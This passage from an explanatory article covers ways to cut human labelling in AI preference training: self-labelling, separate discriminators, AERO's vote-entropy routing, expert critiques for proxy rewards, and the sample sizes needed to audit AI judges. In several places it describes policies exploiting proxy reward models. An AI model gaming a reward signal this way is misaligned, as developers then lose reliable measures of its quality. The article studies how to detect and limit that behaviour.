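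For comparison, Zephyr, which started from the same base model and trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.8%. Replacing the implicit reward with the policy's written judgements gave 9.3%, and an outside reward model gave 11.9%. A larger seed still helped considerably. These are length-corrected win rates after two rounds:

| Seed labels | DPO on the seed alone | With two rounds of self-labelling |
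|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| About 1,000 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| 2,000 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| About 6,000 | 11.4 | 18.5 |

With 2,000 labels, the length-corrected win rate fell slightly from 16.2% after the second round to 15.4% after the third, although results varied by more than that between random seed sets of the same size. The uncorrected win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, which suggests that answers got longer. Length looks like a bigger problem for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its uncorrected win rate rose by more than nine points over DPO on the seed set, but its corrected rate rose by less than one. The method seems to help most when the starting model has had little preference training.

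### A separate judge that learns only from outside labels

Singhal and colleagues keep the judge separate from the policy and keep collecting outside labels to train the judge. Their reward model, which they call a discriminator, labels many of the policy's new answers. Periodically, an oracle labels a small batch, and both models train on it. The discriminator's own labels train only the policy. In an arithmetic task, the oracle supplied 3,600 labels in total and the discriminator 32,000.

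Most of the tasks are artificial, which makes the oracle exact. One program counts the different nouns in an answer, and another counts how many of 30 common words the answer contains. On the common-words task, the method needed 100 oracle labels during training to reach a score that required 300 labels when the policy trained on oracle labels alone. The method had no clear advantage in arithmetic.

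When the discriminator learned only from the policy's initial answers, its accuracy fell as the policy changed, and on some tasks it ended close to 50%, no better than guessing. With small batches of new labels, the discriminator stayed useful and sometimes improved.

The team also tried using the policy's implicit reward in place of the discriminator. Training failed to converge on two tasks and did poorly on a third, but gave the best result on the fourth. A separate copy of the model, trained with DPO on oracle labels only, did about as well as the ordinary reward model. Keeping self-generated labels out of the judge's training therefore seems to matter more than whether its reward is implicit or explicit.

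The evidence from chat is thin. The method earned higher rewards from its oracles than the alternatives did, but it didn't consistently score higher on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 as the oracle, it scored 8.3%, compared with 6.4% for training on GPT-4's labels alone. With a reward model as the oracle, it scored 6.3%, compared with 10.4% for the alternative.

### Sending disagreements to the oracle

Active-learning methods usually ask the oracle about every prompt and choose only which two answers to compare. *AERO* also chooses the prompts. The policy writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts, and 20 small scoring networks, which share one language model, each vote for the best answer. The measure of disagreement is vote entropy:

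$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. A unanimous vote gives 0, an 18–2 split gives 0.33, and a 10–10 split gives 0.69.

A method from image processing, Otsu's method, then divides the batch into prompts with low and high entropy. It tries every possible cut $\tau$ and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0(\tau)\,w_1(\tau)\,\big(u_0(\tau) - u_1(\tau)\big)^2$$

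$w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts below and above the cut, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. For six prompts with entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, a cut in the middle scores 0.174, compared with 0.101 for a cut one place lower and 0.125 for a cut one place higher. The three prompts with the highest entropy therefore go to the oracle.

For prompts that the oracle labels, it compares the answer that one randomly chosen network scores highest with the answer on which the networks' predictions vary most. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident. AERO discards near-ties, where the typical network gives each answer a 29% to 71% chance of winning. The oracle labels everything in the first eight batches because the scoring networks start with random weights.

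The oracle in these experiments was Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that always labels the same pair the same way. The table compares AERO with online DPO, which sends every pair to the oracle, and SEA, an earlier method with a similar ensemble. Win rates are length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, with the number of oracle labels in brackets.

| Policy | Before | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
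|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used at most about half as many labels as online DPO, and about a third fewer than SEA. On Arena-Hard, however, the 8-billion-parameter models were nearly indistinguishable from one another and from the untrained policy. AERO also used more computation, taking about 160 GPU-hours for three runs with the smallest model, compared with 67 for online DPO.

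Choosing prompts by disagreement worked better at every label budget than sending the same share to the oracle at random. But Otsu's threshold rule uses more labels than necessary. In a single run, always sending the 15% of prompts with the highest entropy to the oracle used 10,400 labels, and the resulting model won 66.2% of comparisons with the original. Otsu's rule used about 27,000 labels, and the resulting model won around 64%. The rule compares prompts only with others in the same batch, so it sends some to the oracle even when the ensemble's uncertainty is low on nearly all of them, and accepts some synthetic labels even when uncertainty is high on nearly all of them.

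The more serious weakness is that the scoring networks can all agree on a wrong label, since they share a language model and learn from the same oracle labels. If all 20 score the leap-year answer with the invented Caesar anecdote higher, the vote entropy is zero, so the ensemble supplies the label and the pair never goes to the oracle for correction. CREAM's measure of agreement between successive models also misses errors that the models share.

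In a separate run to measure how often this kind of error occurs, the oracle checked 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled and agreed with 4,876 of the labels, or 76.4%. Nearly a quarter were wrong by the oracle's standard, even though AERO had selected the prompts for agreement and the pairs for confidence. Random errors at that rate would shrink the training update to about 53% of what correct labels would give, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether these errors were random. AERO does at least keep them out of the ensemble's own training.

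### Written comments from an expert

A preference label records only which answer won, whereas a written comment can also explain why. Ye and Benton use comments to improve a proxy reward, a cheap judge that scores most of the outputs. The proxy begins as a copy of the policy with a grading prompt, so the starting point is ordinary self-rewarding. Their basic loop has three steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy until the expert's scores begin to fall.
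2. Have the expert comment on some of the policy's latest outputs.
3. Update the proxy using the comments, and resume training.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A larger model served as the expert in each task. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans.

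For an upper limit, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores until its outputs became too repetitive. This raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They report how much of that gain each method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_{\max} - J_0}$$

where $J_0$ is the expert's average score before training, $J$ is the score after training with the method, and $J_{\max}$ is the upper limit. The table also shows how many fewer expert samples each method used than direct training.

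| Use of expert feedback | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| A grading rubric based on the comments | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy on small batches | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy on large batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped the weaker model, but revising them after the first update helped little further. For Haiku, a rubric was no better than the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed thousands of comments to begin with, and training on a small number initially made the story proxy worse.

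When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for stories on the same amount of data but with only the expert's scores, without the comments, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on only the comments did as well as one trained on both. It also helped to have comments on recent outputs. A new policy trained from scratch recovered the full gap with the proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with the first-round proxy, whose training comments covered only the original policy's stories.

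Two methods of choosing which outputs to comment on improved a prompted proxy no more than random choice did. One chose the outputs on which the proxy's grades varied most, and the other chose those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. This doesn't contradict AERO's result, because each prompt had room for only five to ten examples, and two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did.

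People can't write thousands of critiques as cheaply as Claude Opus can. If an expert took half an hour to read a plan and write a detailed critique, 3,000 critiques would take 1,500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. In the rubric experiments, most of the expert samples went to comparing proxies and checking whether the policy had begun to exploit them, which leaves open how much checking a developer has to pay for.

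### What an audit costs

An audit compares a judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 78.7% of 400 randomly chosen pairs, the same agreement that Yuan and colleagues measured before self-rewarding began. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.787 \times 0.213}{400}} \approx 0.040$$

or about four points either way. At $1 to $10 per comparison, this costs $400 to $4,000.

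The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Yuan and colleagues had an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt and counted every pair among them, so one unusual prompt could affect several pairs. With three pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 400 pairs give only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin grows to five points. Using one pair per prompt avoids the problem.

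Four points is good enough to tell a decent judge from a useless one, but too coarse to follow a judge from round to round. Suppose agreement falls from 78.7% to 75.7%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a new random sample each time, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3516}{0.0009} \approx 3{,}060$$

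pairs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Auditing once before training and once after each of three rounds would take about 12,240 labels, which is 41% of the 30,000 that the fully human run in the earlier budget used.

Errors by the human checkers further increase the number of pairs needed. If the two rates are the judge's true accuracy and 10% of the audit labels are wrong at random, the measured fall is 2.4 points instead of 3, and each sample needs about 5,500 pairs.

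Rechecking the same pairs is much cheaper. The developer keeps one set of human labels and runs both the old judge and the new one on it. Easy and hard pairs then affect both judges alike, and only the pairs on which their verdicts differ contribute to the change. If the judges differ on a share $D$ of the pairs and the fall is $d$, the number needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(D - d^2)}{d^2}$$

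If the judges differ on 10% of pairs ($D = 0.10$) and $d = 0.03$, the set needs about 860 pairs, each labelled once, compared with 6,120 labels for two separate samples. The saving is smaller when the judges disagree more often. If they differ on 20% of pairs, the set needs about 1,730.

The formula that needs fewer labels works only for changes in the judge. Detecting exploitation by the policy requires new labels, because the policy's new answers form different pairs. Reusing the same prompts may help a little, but detecting a small increase in exploitation could still take thousands of labels. The fixed set must also not be used for training or choosing checkpoints, or the judge may do better on it than elsewhere.

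Humans can label even fewer pairs if the developer chooses only those on which the judge and its older versions disagree. When two judges give the same verdict on a pair, both are right or both are wrong, so a human label can't change the measured difference in their accuracy. Of the 860 pairs above, the judges disagree on only about 86, so only those need a human label. The developer can find such disagreements by running both judges on a large pool of unlabelled pairs, which requires only computing.

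The agreement rate on the selected pairs, though, badly misrepresents the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose two judges differ on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and people label 200 of those along with 200 of the other 9,000. The new judge is right on 70 of the disputed pairs and 160 of the undisputed ones. Its raw agreement is 230 out of 400, or 57.5%. To correct for the selection, the developer divides each result by that pair's chance of selection:

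$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{z_i}{q_i}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, the sum covers the labelled pairs, $z_i$ is 1 if the judge agrees with the person and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the chance that pair $i$ was selected. Each disputed pair counts as 5 pairs and each undisputed one as 45, which gives an overall agreement of 75.5%.

The margin on that estimate is 5.0 points, compared with 4.2 for 400 pairs chosen at random, because only half the labels went to the 90% of pairs that largely determine the overall rate. The same labels give a far more precise estimate of the change between the judges, a fall of 3.0 points with a margin of 1.3. Sampling almost at random is therefore better if a developer mainly wants to know how accurate the judge is, while favouring disputed pairs is better for finding out whether it has changed.

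If people check only disputed pairs, the undisputed ones are never selected, and no weighting can correct for that. People would then never see an error that every version of the judge makes, such as accepting the Caesar anecdote. In the example, checking the 200 undisputed pairs reveals 40 errors that comparing the two judges could not have found.
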